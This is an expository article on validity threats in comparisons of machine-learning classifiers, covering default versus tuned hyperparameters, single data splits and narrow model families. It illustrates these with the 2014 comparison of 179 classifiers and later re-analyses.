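# Validity threats in comparisons of machine-learning classifiers: default and tuned settings, single splits and limited model families

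## What a comparison of classifiers claims and how it can go wrong

A classifier assigns cases to classes, such as an email to spam or not spam, a scan to healthy or diseased, or a source file to faulty or sound. Researchers often run several methods for building classifiers on the same data and rank them by how often their predictions are right. Practitioners use these rankings to pick a method, and researchers use them to argue that a new method improves on older ones. But the rankings come from experiments, which can mislead. Cruzes and ben Othmane, in *Threats to Validity in Empirical Software Security Research*, use the term "validity threat" for a specific way a study might be wrong. In comparisons of classifiers, much of the trouble comes from three habits: running each method at its software's default settings, scoring it on a single split of the data, and including only a few kinds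 of model.

### Two classifiers and one table

Suppose a hospital holds records on 1,000 discharged patients. Each record has twenty *features*, such as age, diagnosis and length of stay, and one *label*, which shows whether the patient came back within thirty days. An analyst wants to predict the label for future patients and tries two methods. *Gradient-boosted trees* add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A *neural network* passes the features through layers of weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights.

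Both methods are *learning algorithms*, procedures that turn training data into a *trained model*. A trained model is the fixed prediction rule that one run produces. People use "classifier" for both the algorithm and the model, which causes some of the trouble described below. The analyst makes one *split* of the 1,000 rows into 600 for training, 200 for a *validation set* used to choose among settings, and 200 held out as a *test set*.

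There are settings to choose because every learning algorithm has *hyperparameters*, values that somebody must fix before training starts, such as the number of trees or the learning rate (the size of each correction). When the user gives no values, the software library fills in its own, the *default settings*. The alternative is *tuning*, which means trying several configurations and keeping the one that scores best on validation data. Mantovani, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Default Values*, write the goal of tuning as

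$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h} f(a, d, h)$$

where $f$ is the predictive performance of learning algorithm $a$ on data set $d$ with the hyperparameter configuration $h$. Nobody can try every $h$. In practice the analyst searches a limited set of values under a *search budget*, a cap on the number of configurations or on computing time.

The test set comes last, to score the final choice. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies validity theory to machine-learning benchmarks, makes it a condition of generalising from a score that the evaluation data and the tested model be independent. An analyst who peeks at test scores while choosing settings breaks that condition, and the reported score tends to come out too high. Our analyst does not peek, and gets this:

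| Classifier | Correct, out of 200 test patients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 173 | 86.5% |
| Neural network | 168 | 84.0% |

These numbers depend partly on chance. The network starts from random weights, which are determined by a *random seed*, a number passed to the software. Another seed would have produced a somewhat different network from the same rows, and so would another split of the data. *Cross-validation* reduces the dependence on a single split by training and scoring on several splits of the same data and averaging the scores.

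The two classifiers also come from only two *model families*, each a group of learning algorithms built on the same principle. The analyst could have included others, such as *tabular foundation models*, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables. These models make predictions on a new table by taking its training rows as input.

### What "better" refers to

Most readers of the table would conclude that boosted trees are better. This can mean that this set of trees, fitted to these patients, will make fewer mistakes in future than this network, which is all a hospital planning to install one of the two models needs to know. It can also mean that gradient boosting, as a procedure, tends to produce better models than neural-network training does on data of this sort, which is the kind of claim research papers usually make. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau,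 2026) separates the two claims and gives each its own quantity.

For a trained model $g$, the quantity is its error over the whole population of cases:

$$R(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ell(g(x), y)\right]$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the features and label of a randomly drawn case, and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. $R(g)$ is then the share of all such patients the model would misclassify.

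A learning algorithm $F$ takes a training set $D$ of $n$ rows and a seed $\xi$, and returns a trained model $F(D, \xi)$. Its quantity is the expected error over all the training sets and seeds it might have received:

$$R_n(F) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[R(F(D, \xi))\right]$$

The research claim "A is better than B" now has a definite meaning, $R_n(A) < R_n(B)$. A toy case shows how far it can drift from the claim about trained models. Imagine that only two training sets and two seeds are possible, all equally likely, and that the true error rate of every resulting model is known, in percent:

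| Learning algorithm | Set 1, seed 1 | Set 1, seed 2 | Set 2, seed 1 | Set 2, seed 2 | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 14 | 17 | 17 | 15 |
| B | 15 | 13 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

A researcher who ran only set 1 with seed 1 would find A's model three points ahead of B's. That result is correct for those two models, but the algorithms rank in the opposite order. To compare the algorithms, the researcher needs more training sets and more seeds. A larger test set would not help, because the figures in the table are already true error rates.

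The definition fixes the training size $n$, because an algorithm that beats another with 800 rows may lose to it with 80,000. $F$ covers the whole training procedure. Eve and colleagues count tuning as part of the learning algorithm, along with steps such as early stopping (halting training once the validation score stops improving), provided that these steps use only the training data. In this sense, the analyst's 200 validation rows belong to $D$. Gradient boosting at library defaults and gradient boosting tuned over a hundred configurations are therefore two different learning algorithms, with two different expected errors. A paper's claim about the rank of "gradient boosting" is incomplete unless the paper specifies which of them it ran.

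### Four kinds of validity

Social scientists who ran experiments outside the laboratory developed the usual vocabulary for sorting such errors. Campbell and Stanley (1963) used only internal and external validity, and Cook and Campbell (1979) extended the list to four kinds. They separated construct from external validity mostly because the list of threats had grown very long and dividing it made it easier to remember, according to *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002). *Experimentation in Software Engineering* (Wohlin, Runeson and colleagues, 2nd ed., 2024) adapted the four kinds for experiments on software, and *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) restated them for experiments on large pretrained models.

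*Conclusion validity* is about whether the statistical evidence supports the stated difference or ranking. In the hospital example, the boosted trees classified five more of the 200 patients correctly than the network did. The network might well have come out ahead on another 200 patients.

*Internal validity* is about whether the difference in scores comes from the methods compared rather than something else in the set-up. If the analyst had spent a week tuning the trees but run the network with its default settings, the tuning could explain the gap of 2.5 points. König and colleagues give a larger-scale example. Newer models with a new architecture score higher, but their training data changed over the same years, so the architecture need not be the cause. Shadish and colleagues define an effect as the difference between what happened under a treatment and what would have happened without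 it. Nobody can observe both in studies of people, but experiments on classifiers have an advantage because both methods can receive exactly the same rows. *General-Purpose Decision Models for AI Configuration Tuning* (2026), for instance, fixed the encoding of the features, paired the initial samples and used identical splits for the prediction methods.

*Construct validity* is the extent to which a score measures the quality it is claimed to measure. Suppose 40 of the 200 test patients returned to hospital. A rule that predicts "will not return" for everyone scores 80% but is useless. The trees might get their 173 correct predictions by identifying 18 of the 40 returning patients and 155 of the other 160, while the network gets its 168 by identifying 28 and 140. A hospital that wants to telephone patients at risk would probably prefer the network, despite its lower accuracy. For such reasons,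 many studies instead report the *AUC*, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

A finding has *external validity* if it holds for other data sets, model families and conditions. The hospital's table does not show that boosted trees would also lead on another hospital's patients, or on a table with ten times as many rows.

### What the three habits put at risk

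A classifier's score at default settings may reflect the library author's choice of values rather than the method's quality. Mantovani and colleagues point out that implementations of the same algorithm can have different defaults, so the same method could rank differently depending on which library the researcher installed. How much this matters depends on the claim. A study of what users get by installing a library and changing nothing should test the defaults. If the claim is about what boosted trees or neural networks can do, a default score may be a poor measure of that, which is a problem of construct validity. If the defaults suit one classifier better than another, the ranking also partly reflects how well each library's author chose them, which is a problem of internal validity.

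A single split mainly threatens conclusion validity, because the measured difference between classifiers may be noise. This noise comes partly from which cases landed in the test set and partly from which cases the algorithms trained on. The toy table above isolates the noise from the training cases. Internal validity is at risk only if the competing methods received different splits, which is easy to avoid.

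When a study compares few model families, its "best" classifier is only the best of those tested, even if the scores are sound. *On the Need of Preserving Order of Data* (2018), a study of how to validate models that predict software defects, used no boosting-based or neural-network classifiers. The paper acknowledges this and responds that its set of classifiers was varied and large by the standards of similar work. That answer is fair but partial, because the study still cannot show how a boosted model would have ranked. A related problem arises when a study tests one neural network and reports the result as if it covered all of them. A poor result may reflect only that network's design.

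### One threat under several headings

Papers in this field usually have a section on threats to validity, but they disagree about which type of validity a given threat affects. *When Data Quality Issues Collide* (2025), a study of defect prediction, puts both its default hyperparameters and its single split under internal validity. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) puts default hyperparameters under construct validity. *Contrasting the Hyperparameter Tuning Impact Across Software Defect Prediction Scenarios* (2025) lists the splitting method under construct validity and the range of hyperparameter values searched under internal validity, while *On the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions* (2023) lists the limits of a hyperparameter search under construct validity. The choice of classification models is a threat to external validity in *A Novel Metric for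 Measuring Data Quality in Classification Applications (extended version)* (2023) and to construct validity in *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos*. Mantovani and colleagues discuss their statistical tests under conclusion validity, while *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics* (2018) lists unsuitable tests under construct validity. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes construct validity itself as "an external validity issue".

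Only some of this is carelessness. In *Identifying, categorizing and mitigating threats to validity in software engineering secondary studies*, Ampatzoglou, Bibi and colleagues (2019) found the same problem in literature reviews and suggested that overlapping categories were one reason. When Shadish and colleagues redrew the border between construct and external validity in 2002, they said they were unsure whether the change would clarify or confuse. The right heading for a threat also depends on the claim, as default settings show.

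The mechanism is more useful than the heading because researchers can test it. They can tune the network if defaults may have held it back, or split the data again if the first split may have favoured the trees, and see whether the order of the classifiers changes. Wyrich and Apel (2024), in *Evidence Tetris in the Pixelated World of Validity Threats*, want researchers to support their lists of threats with evidence of how much each one matters, instead of relying on intuition alone. Common practice falls short of this. Lago, Runeson and colleagues (2024), in *Threats to Validity in Software Engineering*, read 91 award-winning papers and judged the treatment of threats shallow in 51 and absent in another 20.

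### Defaults or tuning

There are decent reasons to compare methods at their default settings. It takes little compute, and anyone with the same version of the library can repeat it. Many users never change the defaults, so the scores describe what those users would get. *When Data Quality Issues Collide* adds that defaults avoid the bias of selective tuning, where a researcher tunes one method carefully and neglects the rest. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* goes further, arguing that tuning may be irrelevant to a study that sets out to measure the accuracy of classifiers whether or not they are tuned. That seems right only if nobody reads the scores as the best the methods can achieve.

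Tuning comes closer than default settings to showing what a method can do, but it takes more computation. For a method with four hyperparameters, trying every combination of five values for each gives 625 configurations. Scoring them all by five-fold cross-validation takes 3,125 training runs, compared with five for the default configuration. The amount of computation also led Mantovani and colleagues to propose a compromise, a small pool of preset configurations that the user tries in turn.

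Tuning can also favour one method, sometimes unintentionally. If each hyperparameter gets five values, a method with four hyperparameters gets 625 configurations and a rival with two gets only 25, so the larger method has 25 times as many chances to find a good one. Giving both methods 25 configurations evens out the count but leaves the larger search space much more thinly explored. The choice of ranges can also favour a new method, because its inventors generally know which ranges suit it but may have to guess for the older methods. For *Contrasting the Hyperparameter Tuning Impact Across Software Defect Prediction Scenarios*, the researchers took ranges from earlier work where they could and otherwise relied on a fixed setting of their software. They acknowledged that both the boundaries and the number of values per hyperparameter can influence the result.

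## 179 classifiers on 121 data sets

Researchers who propose a new classifier usually compare it with a few related ones on a few data sets. In *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?*, Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues (2014) compared 179 classifiers from 17 families on 121 data sets and concluded that the random forest is "clearly the best family of classifiers". A *random forest* grows hundreds of decision trees, each from a random sample of the rows and with a random choice of features at every split, and combines their predictions by vote.

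The study's problems lie in how it scored the classifiers and interpreted the scores. A narrow choice of models is hardly an issue, since few studies before or since have included so many kinds. The team put its results and data partitions online, and two years later Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey (2016) used them in *Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?* to show that the study's conclusion did not follow.

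### How the team ran the contest

The data came mostly from the UCI repository, a public collection that machine-learning researchers have long used for testing. In March 2013 the repository listed 165 classification data sets. The team dropped 57, including 25 that were too large for its programs, and added four of its own on fish egg cells. Some data sets had several labels or several sets of features for the same cases, so the team counted them more than once, which brought the total to 121. The smallest, "trains", has 10 rows and the largest has 130,064.

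The classifiers were ready-made programs from the data-mining toolkit Weka, the statistics language R, Matlab and C. Many of the R programs ran through *caret*, a package that gives them a common interface and tunes them automatically. A "classifier" in this study is therefore a program together with a way of choosing its settings, so the same learning algorithm could appear several times.

For most data sets the procedure went like this:

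1. The team turned categories into whole numbers, replaced missing values with zero, and rescaled each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. It split the rows once, at random, into two halves with equal numbers of each class. A classifier with settings to tune trained on one half under each configuration, and the team kept the configuration with the highest accuracy on the other half.
3. It then put the two halves back together and scored the chosen configuration by four-fold cross-validation, each time training on three quarters of the rows.

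For the nineteen data sets that came with their own test files, the team scored the classifiers on those files instead. All classifiers received the same partitions, but tuning was less uniform. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues write that they tuned the majority of the classifiers. Wainberg and colleagues went through the descriptions and could name only 55 with tunable settings, "and possibly others". Most of the rest presumably ran at fixed values.

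The main ranking ordered the classifiers by *mean rank*. On each data set the most accurate classifier gets rank 1 and the least accurate rank 179, and a classifier's mean rank is its average over the 121 data sets, so lower is better. A parallel version of the random forest came first with 32.9, followed by another tuned random forest with 33.1. A *support vector machine* with a Gaussian kernel came third with 36.8. Support vector machines fit the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, and the Gaussian kernel allows that boundary to curve. The parallel random forest had the best accuracy on only 12 of the 121 data sets, but on 102 of them it reached more than 90% of the best accuracy that any classifier achieved.

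### Errors in the scores

The most serious error is testing classifiers on rows already used to tune them. With a data set of 1,000 rows, for example, the team would pick the settings that did best on 500 of them, then cross-validate on all 1,000, so half of the final score would come from rows used to choose the settings. Wainberg and colleagues found this flaw in 102 of the 121 data sets, all those without a separate test file. In these, the test data included the tuning data, although Fernández-Delgado and colleagues had argued that no bias was possible because tuning and testing "use different data sets".

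The leak makes the accuracies unreliable as estimates for new data, and the size of the inflation is unknown because nobody reran the whole comparison with clean test data. The leak probably favoured competing methods more than the forests, because a method that tries more configurations has a better chance of finding one that happens to suit the reused rows. The two top forests tried 4 and 10 values of a single setting. The support vector machine in third place searched two settings over wide ranges, which comes to 500 combinations if the team tried every whole power of two. A third forest, with fixed settings, could not gain from the leak and still averaged 81.9%, against 82.3% for the best tuned forest.

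Wainberg and colleagues also found that the cross-validation did not match the paper's description. Proper four-fold cross-validation tests every row exactly once. In the 10-row data set "trains", the four test sets were rows {2, 9}, {4, 9}, {4, 9} and {4, 7}. Rows 4 and 9 were tested three times each, rows 2 and 7 once, and the other six never. A model that classified only rows 4 and 9 correctly would score 50%, 100%, 100% and 50%, an average of 75%, although its accuracy across all ten rows would be 20%.

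Of the 21,659 pairings of a classifier with a data set, 449 ended in an error, from causes such as lack of memory or too few rows in a class. The team left these out when it averaged each classifier's accuracy, which can raise the average of a classifier that fails on hard data sets. Suppose two equally good methods would score 95%, 90% and 40% on three data sets, but one of them crashes on the third. The method that crashed averages 92.5%, while the one that ran on all three averages 75%.

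Wainberg and colleagues recalculated the averages of the top eight classifiers using only the data sets that all eight had completed:

| Classifier | Published average (%) | Corrected average (%) | Failed data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme learning machine, Gaussian kernel | 81.96 | 81.84 | 7 |
| Random forest, tuned with caret | 82.30 | 81.78 | 1 |
| Random forest, fixed settings | 81.93 | 81.58 | 1 |
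| Random forest, parallel, tuned with caret | 81.96 | 81.32 | 0 |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel, in C | 81.81 | 81.30 | 2 |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel, caret, one setting tuned | 81.43 | 81.17 | 6 |
| Support vector machine, polynomial kernel, caret | 81.19 | 81.06 | 6 |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel, caret, two settings tuned | 81.04 | 80.82 | 6 |

The new leader is an *extreme learning machine*, which the study counts as a neural network. Its basic form keeps the weights into the hidden layer random and trains only the output weights. Its lead of 0.06 points is meaningless, as Wainberg and colleagues say. Restricting the averages to the shared data sets lowered the score of the parallel forest, which never failed, by 0.64 points, so the discarded data sets must have been easier than average for it. The extreme learning machine lost only 0.12 points,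 and its average already excluded seven of those data sets because it had failed on them. Leaving out failures had therefore hurt the method that failed most, the reverse of the toy example.

The corrected averages ignore reliability. Someone who needs a program that runs on any data set has good reason to penalize a classifier that crashed on seven. For the mean ranks, the team did fill in the missing results, giving a failed classifier the average accuracy of all 179 on that data set. Because the 179 include some very weak methods, this penalizes a strong classifier harshly. If the substitution lowered the extreme learning machine by 60 places on each of the seven data sets where it failed, its mean rank would be about 3.5 worse for that reason alone (7 × 60 / 121). The published gap between it and the leading random forest was 6.7.

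### What counts as a family

Fernández-Delgado and colleagues gave three reasons for calling random forests the best family. All eight forests finished in the top 25, the family had the best mean rank and the best minimum rank, and three of the top five classifiers were forests.

A family's mean rank depends on which classifiers it includes. One of the 12 rule-based classifiers ignores the features and always predicts the most common class. The team included it as a baseline, but it still counts towards the family's mean rank, which would improve from 106.6 to 102.3 without it. The worst of the 21 neural networks, with a mean rank of 126.2, is the team's own design, which trades accuracy for speed. Weaker versions also worsen the average for support vector machines. The whole family averages 55.4, against 46.7 for the forests, but the best four support vector machines average 39.4, against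 38.3 for the best four forests.

Comparing families by their best member instead favors large families, which have more chances to rank first. If all 179 classifiers were equally good and luck decided the order, one of the 24 bagging methods would rank first 13% of the time and one of the two stacking methods 1% of the time. (Bagging and stacking both combine several models.) This objection hardly weakens the case for the forests, which had only eight entries.

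Wainberg and colleagues point out that the three random forests in the top five are all the same R program, *randomForest*. One version runs in parallel, two go through caret, and they differ in how they set the number of features considered at each split. If the program is counted once, the top five reduces to one random forest and two support vector machines. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues had anticipated the charge of redundancy and replied that other forests in the top 25 are different algorithms. That is true, and it supports the weaker claim that forests are dependable. But those forests have mean ranks between 47.6 and 60.5, well behind the four best support vector machines.

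The borders between families are also uncertain. The study lists the tuned version of C5.0, a program that boosts decision trees, under boosting, but its comparison of families counts C5.0's mean rank of 42.9 under decision trees. Without C5.0, the best decision tree has a rank of 74.0, which moves the family from among the leaders to the middle of the ranking.

### Testing a difference across data sets

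Judging whether the forests beat the support vector machines at all requires a statistical test. Each data set supplies one difference $d_i$ between the accuracies of the two classifiers. From these differences, the test computes a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if neither classifier were better in general. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

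The *paired t-test* divides the average difference by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of data sets and $s_d$ the standard deviation of the differences. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, warns against it for three reasons. It treats a gain of two points on an easy data set as equal to a gain of two points on a hard one, one extreme data set can distort it, and with fewer than about 30 data sets it needs normally distributed differences.

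Demšar recommends the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* instead. It orders the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and gives the smallest rank 1. It then adds up the ranks of the data sets that each classifier won, with ties shared equally, and takes the smaller sum, $T$. If the classifiers are equally good, the two sums should be similar. For larger $N$ one can use

$$z = \frac{T - \frac{1}{4}N(N+1)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{24}N(N+1)(2N+1)}}$$

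and call the difference significant when $z$ is below −1.96. Demšar's own example compares a decision-tree program at one fixed setting with the same program tuned, on 14 data sets. The tuned version had the higher AUC on ten, the lower on two, and tied on two. The rank sums were 93 and 12, which gives $z = -2.54$, so tuning made a significant difference.

Fernández-Delgado and colleagues used paired t-tests to compare the parallel forest with the next nine classifiers. The p-value against the leading support vector machine was 0.834. Only two of the nine comparisons were significant, those with C5.0 (p = 0.001) and a committee of small neural networks (p = 0.033). A strict correction for nine comparisons lowers the threshold to about 0.006, which only the C5.0 comparison meets. The researchers acknowledge in their abstract that the difference between the forest and the support vector machine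 is not significant, but they make the claim about the best family two sentences later.

Wainberg and colleagues object to these tests because the differences were far from normally distributed and because the team had filled in failed runs with 82%, the random forest's average over all data sets. A program that crashed on every data set would have scored about the same as the winner. The objection to the 82% is plainly right, but non-normality matters less with 121 data sets than it would with ten. Neither objection changes the outcome. When Wainberg and colleagues dropped the failed runs and used the Wilcoxon test, the p-value for the support vector machine was 0.8, and the same two classifiers as before had p-values below 0.05.

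Fernández-Delgado and colleagues had one more argument for the forest. It beat the support vector machine on 56 data sets and lost on 55, but they reported that its wins were larger, adding up to 193.8 points against 139.8 for its losses. Wainberg and colleagues checked the published results and found that these sums belonged to the other tuned forest. The right figures for the top-ranked one are 220.4 and 219.6. Both programs had run on 119 data sets, so the average advantage is

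$$\frac{220.4 - 219.6}{119} \approx 0.007 \text{ percentage points,}$$

or about one extra correct prediction in every 15,000. The published averages had suggested a lead of 0.15 points, and nearly all of that came from the treatment of failed runs. For the other forest the sums do work out to a lead of roughly 0.45 points, but the Wilcoxon p-value is again 0.8.

### Why mean ranks can mislead

The gap in mean ranks, 32.9 against 36.8, looks more solid than 0.007 points. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, give the usual test for such a gap between classifiers A and B:

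$$z = \frac{|\bar{R}_A - \bar{R}_B|}{\sqrt{m(m+1)/(6n)}}$$

with $m$ classifiers and $n$ data sets. For 179 classifiers and 121 data sets the denominator is about 6.7 ranks, so the gap of 3.9 is only 0.6 standard errors. A test that allows for all 15,931 possible pairs would demand a gap of about 31 ranks. Some thirty classifiers lie within that distance of the winner.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using this test, because its result for two classifiers depends on which others are in the comparison. Suppose a forest and a support vector machine each win on half of the data sets, so both have a mean rank of 1.5, and a researcher adds two slightly weaker copies of the forest. Where the support vector machine wins, it still ranks first and the forest second. Where the forest wins, its copies also beat the support vector machine, which drops to fourth. The support vector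 machine's mean rank is now 2.5 and the forest's is still 1.5, although their results against each other are the same. The 2014 comparison included near-copies of both forests and support vector machines, so it is hard to say which gained. The Wilcoxon test avoids the problem because it uses only the results of the two classifiers being compared.

### The methods still in contention

A high p-value does not prove that two methods are equally good. Wainer (2016), in *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets*, directly examined whether methods were equally good, using a cleaner experiment on nearly the same data. He used one program per method, split each data set in half, tuned by cross-validation within one half, tested on the other, and then swapped the halves. He also included gradient-boosted trees, which the 2014 team had left out because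 the program did not work with more than two classes.

Random forests, support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel and gradient-boosted trees took the top three places, with no significant differences among them. Wainer then estimated the probability that the true gap between two methods was too small to matter. He set the limit at 1.12 percentage points, the median change in a good classifier's error from one half of a data set to the other. The probability was 83% for the forest and the support vector machine, 74% for the forest and boosted trees, and 64% for boosted trees and the support vector machine. An ordinary neural network came fourth, significantly behind all three. One weakness of the experiment is that Wainer made 65 data sets binary by assigning their classes alternately to two groups, and few real problems have classes grouped this way.

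Wainer also noticed that in the team's files for the 19 data sets with separate test files, the training rows were rescaled but the test rows were not. If the comparison used the files as they were, the scores on those data sets are of little use for judging any method. This might explain why the winning forest reached only 13% of the best accuracy on one of them, a set of hearing-disorder records.

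The most recent re-analysis replaces the average with a different measure of success. Painsky (2025), in *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm*, asks which classifier is most likely to come first on a new data set. The method, *subset selection*, returns a list of candidates that contains the true favourite with a chosen level of confidence. A classifier stays on the list if its share of wins $\hat{p}$ is close enough to the leader's share $\hat{p}_{[1]}$. When there are many data sets, the permitted distance at 95% confidence is

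$$D = 2 \times 1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}_{[1]}\,(1-\hat{p}_{[1]})}{n}}$$

Painsky removed duplicate versions by keeping only 36 classifiers written in R. The random forest won on 25.6% of the data sets, AdaBoost (an older form of boosting) on 13.7%, and a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the labels of the most similar training rows, on 7.7%. These shares are consistent with 30, 16 and 9 wins out of 117. The formula then gives $D = 0.158$, so a classifier needs a share of at least 9.8% to remain a candidate for best, which rules out the nearest-neighbour method but not AdaBoost. Painsky used a more cautious version of the rule and also concluded, at 95% confidence, that the random forest and AdaBoost are the only candidates.

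That result seems to partly support the 2014 claim, but it depends heavily on the choice of 36 classifiers. Painsky seems to have used the programs that ran in R without caret, since the 2014 paper has exactly 36 of them. They exclude the extreme learning machine, a Matlab program, and include a support vector machine only as part of a bagging method. In the full comparison, the extreme learning machine did best on 13.2% of the data sets, the support vector machine on 10.7% and the top forest on 9.9%. Painsky's result therefore reduces the number of R programs that could be the best, but it does not help settle whether forests are better than support vector machines. Even within the 36, a test on mean ranks could not show that 28 of them were worse than the leader.

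The 2014 comparison identified a group of strong methods, mainly random forests and Gaussian-kernel support vector machines, but no single winner. The order within the group changes with the data. On the 55 two-class data sets, the committee of small neural networks came first and the forest fifth, although the forest had done significantly better than the committee overall. Random forests remain a sensible first choice for practitioners because they seldom do badly and need little tuning. Newer kernel methods have since joined the group. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), one such method averages 85.4% on the same 121 data sets, against 82.0% for the best forest of 2014. Two methods of this kind also outperform random forests in *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025).

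## What default settings cost each learning algorithm

The 2014 comparison of 179 classifiers tuned some programs and ran others at fixed settings, so its ranking partly reflects those settings. Some learning algorithms perform almost as well at their default settings as when tuned, while others drop from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

### Opposite rankings from the same benchmark

Bagnall and Cawley (2018), in *On the Use of Default Parameter Settings in the Empirical Evaluation*, tell a story about two Muppets. Dr Bunsen Honeydew invents a classifier and tests it on 17 data sets against three established methods, two of them support vector machines. He splits most of the data sets 100 times and uses the recommended statistical tests. His classifier gets the best mean rank and significantly outperforms both support vector machines. Before Honeydew publishes, his assistant Beaker repeats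 the work. Beaker gets identical scores for the new classifier, but it has the worst mean rank, and one of the support vector machines significantly outperforms it.

To save computing time, Honeydew set all the rivals' hyperparameters to 1, while Beaker tuned them separately on every training set. The results attributed to these invented characters are real, and the "new" classifier was an ordinary small neural network. It also had an advantage over Honeydew's untuned rivals because, for each split, the software trained eight networks and kept the one that scored best on a criterion computed from the training data.

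Honeydew mistook a result about three methods with every hyperparameter set to 1 for a result about the methods in general. More splits or stricter tests would not have exposed this mistake, because the rivals really were worse at those settings.

### Support vector machines and forests in Weka

Bagnall and Cawley also ran experiments on the 121 data sets from 2014, using the toolkit Weka and 30 random splits of each data set. They first compared a Gaussian kernel for support vector machines with a linear kernel, which can draw only straight boundaries. With suitable hyperparameters, a Gaussian kernel can approximate a linear one, so it should do at least about as well.

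At Weka's defaults, the linear kernel beat the Gaussian kernel on 101 data sets and lost on 12, with an average lead of more than 12 percentage points in accuracy. Even a nearest-neighbour classifier beat the Gaussian kernel on 82 data sets. After tuning, the Gaussian kernel beat the linear kernel on 77 data sets and was 2.8 points more accurate on average. Tuning added 16.5 points to the Gaussian kernel's accuracy but only 1.8 to the linear kernel's.

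The formula for the Gaussian kernel suggests why the default did so badly. The kernel measures the similarity of two cases $x$ and $x'$ as

$$K(x, x') = e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x' \rVert^2}$$

and Weka's default for $\gamma$ was 0.01. If a data set has 20 features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, the squared distance between two cases is at most 20. Their similarity is therefore at least $e^{-0.2}$, or 0.82, however different they are. With so little contrast, the classifier can hardly tell the cases apart unless another hyperparameter, the penalty $C$ for training errors, is large. Weka set $C$ to 1. Bagnall and Cawley suggest $\gamma = 0.25$ and $C = 256$ as better defaults. At that $\gamma$, similarities in the example range from 0.007 to 1.

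One of their figures is probably a mistake. They report that tuning the Gaussian kernel raised accuracy on the statlog-vehicle data set from 30.91% to 98.99%, but their table lists 82.05% for the tuned classifier. The averages do not depend much on any one data set.

Weka's defaults also made random forests less accurate, even though random forests have a reputation for working well without tuning. In the 2014 results, a random forest written in R came fifth and Weka's came 25th, although both used 500 trees. The only apparent difference was the number of features tried at each split. With $m$ features in total, R's program used $\sqrt{m}$ and Weka's used $\log_2(m+1)$, which for 100 features means 10 and about 7. When Bagnall and Cawley ran Weka's forest with $\sqrt{m}$, it became significantly more accurate and no longer differed significantly from the one in R.

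The number of trees mattered more. Weka's default was ten, and a forest of that size beat the tuned Gaussian kernel on only 31 data sets. With 200 or more trees, the two did not differ significantly. *Rotation forests*, which recombine the features differently before growing each tree, also had a default of ten. At that size they matched the tuned support vector machine, but with 50 or more trees they were more accurate on 65% of the data sets. Bagnall and Cawley believe this default is the main reason researchers had paid rotation forests so little attention.

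They then added logistic regression, a much older method. At default settings, it significantly outperformed the Gaussian support vector machine, did about as well as the random forest and lost only to the rotation forest. After tuning, all three newer methods significantly outperformed it. The rotation forest came first, beating the support vector machine on 75 data sets and losing on 35, though its average lead was only 1.2 points. The tuning search covered 16 configurations for each forest and 625 for the support vector machine.

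### Measuring the loss

Weka's defaults might be unusually poor. Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2019), in *Tunability*, measured the cost of defaults for six learning algorithms written in R, on 38 data sets with two classes each. They define the *tunability* of an algorithm on data set $j$ as

$$d^{(j)} = R^{(j)}(\theta^{\star}) - R^{(j)}(\theta^{(j)\star})$$

where $R^{(j)}$ is the expected error on that data set, $\theta^{\star}$ a reference default and $\theta^{(j)\star}$ the best configuration for that data set. Averaging over the data sets gives the algorithm's overall tunability. For example, if a default has errors of 0.20 and 0.10 on two data sets, and the best configurations have 0.14 and 0.09, the losses are 0.06 and 0.01 and the tunability is 0.035.

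The reference can be the library's default or a computed one. Probst and colleagues computed theirs by looking for the configuration with the lowest average error over many data sets. Trying every configuration on every data set would have taken too long, so they ran up to 500,000 random experiments per algorithm and trained a random forest on the results to predict the score of any configuration. They then searched 100,000 random configurations for the one with the best predicted scores. To check that a computed default also worked on new data sets, they repeatedly computed it from four fifths of the data sets and evaluated it on the rest.

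The table gives the average loss in AUC compared with the best configuration:

| Learning algorithm | Loss at library default | Loss at computed default, new data sets | Recovered by the computed default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net (logistic regression with penalized weights) | 0.069 | 0.037 | 0.032 |
| Support vector machine | 0.056 | 0.048 | 0.008 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.043 | 0.017 | 0.026 |
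| Single decision tree | 0.038 | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.031 | 0.006 | 0.025 |
| Random forest | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

These losses are large enough to determine which algorithm wins a comparison. If boosted trees and random forests performed equally well with their best settings, the forests would lead by 0.033 with the library defaults and by 0.010 with the computed defaults. Part of the forests' good reputation may therefore come from their defaults.

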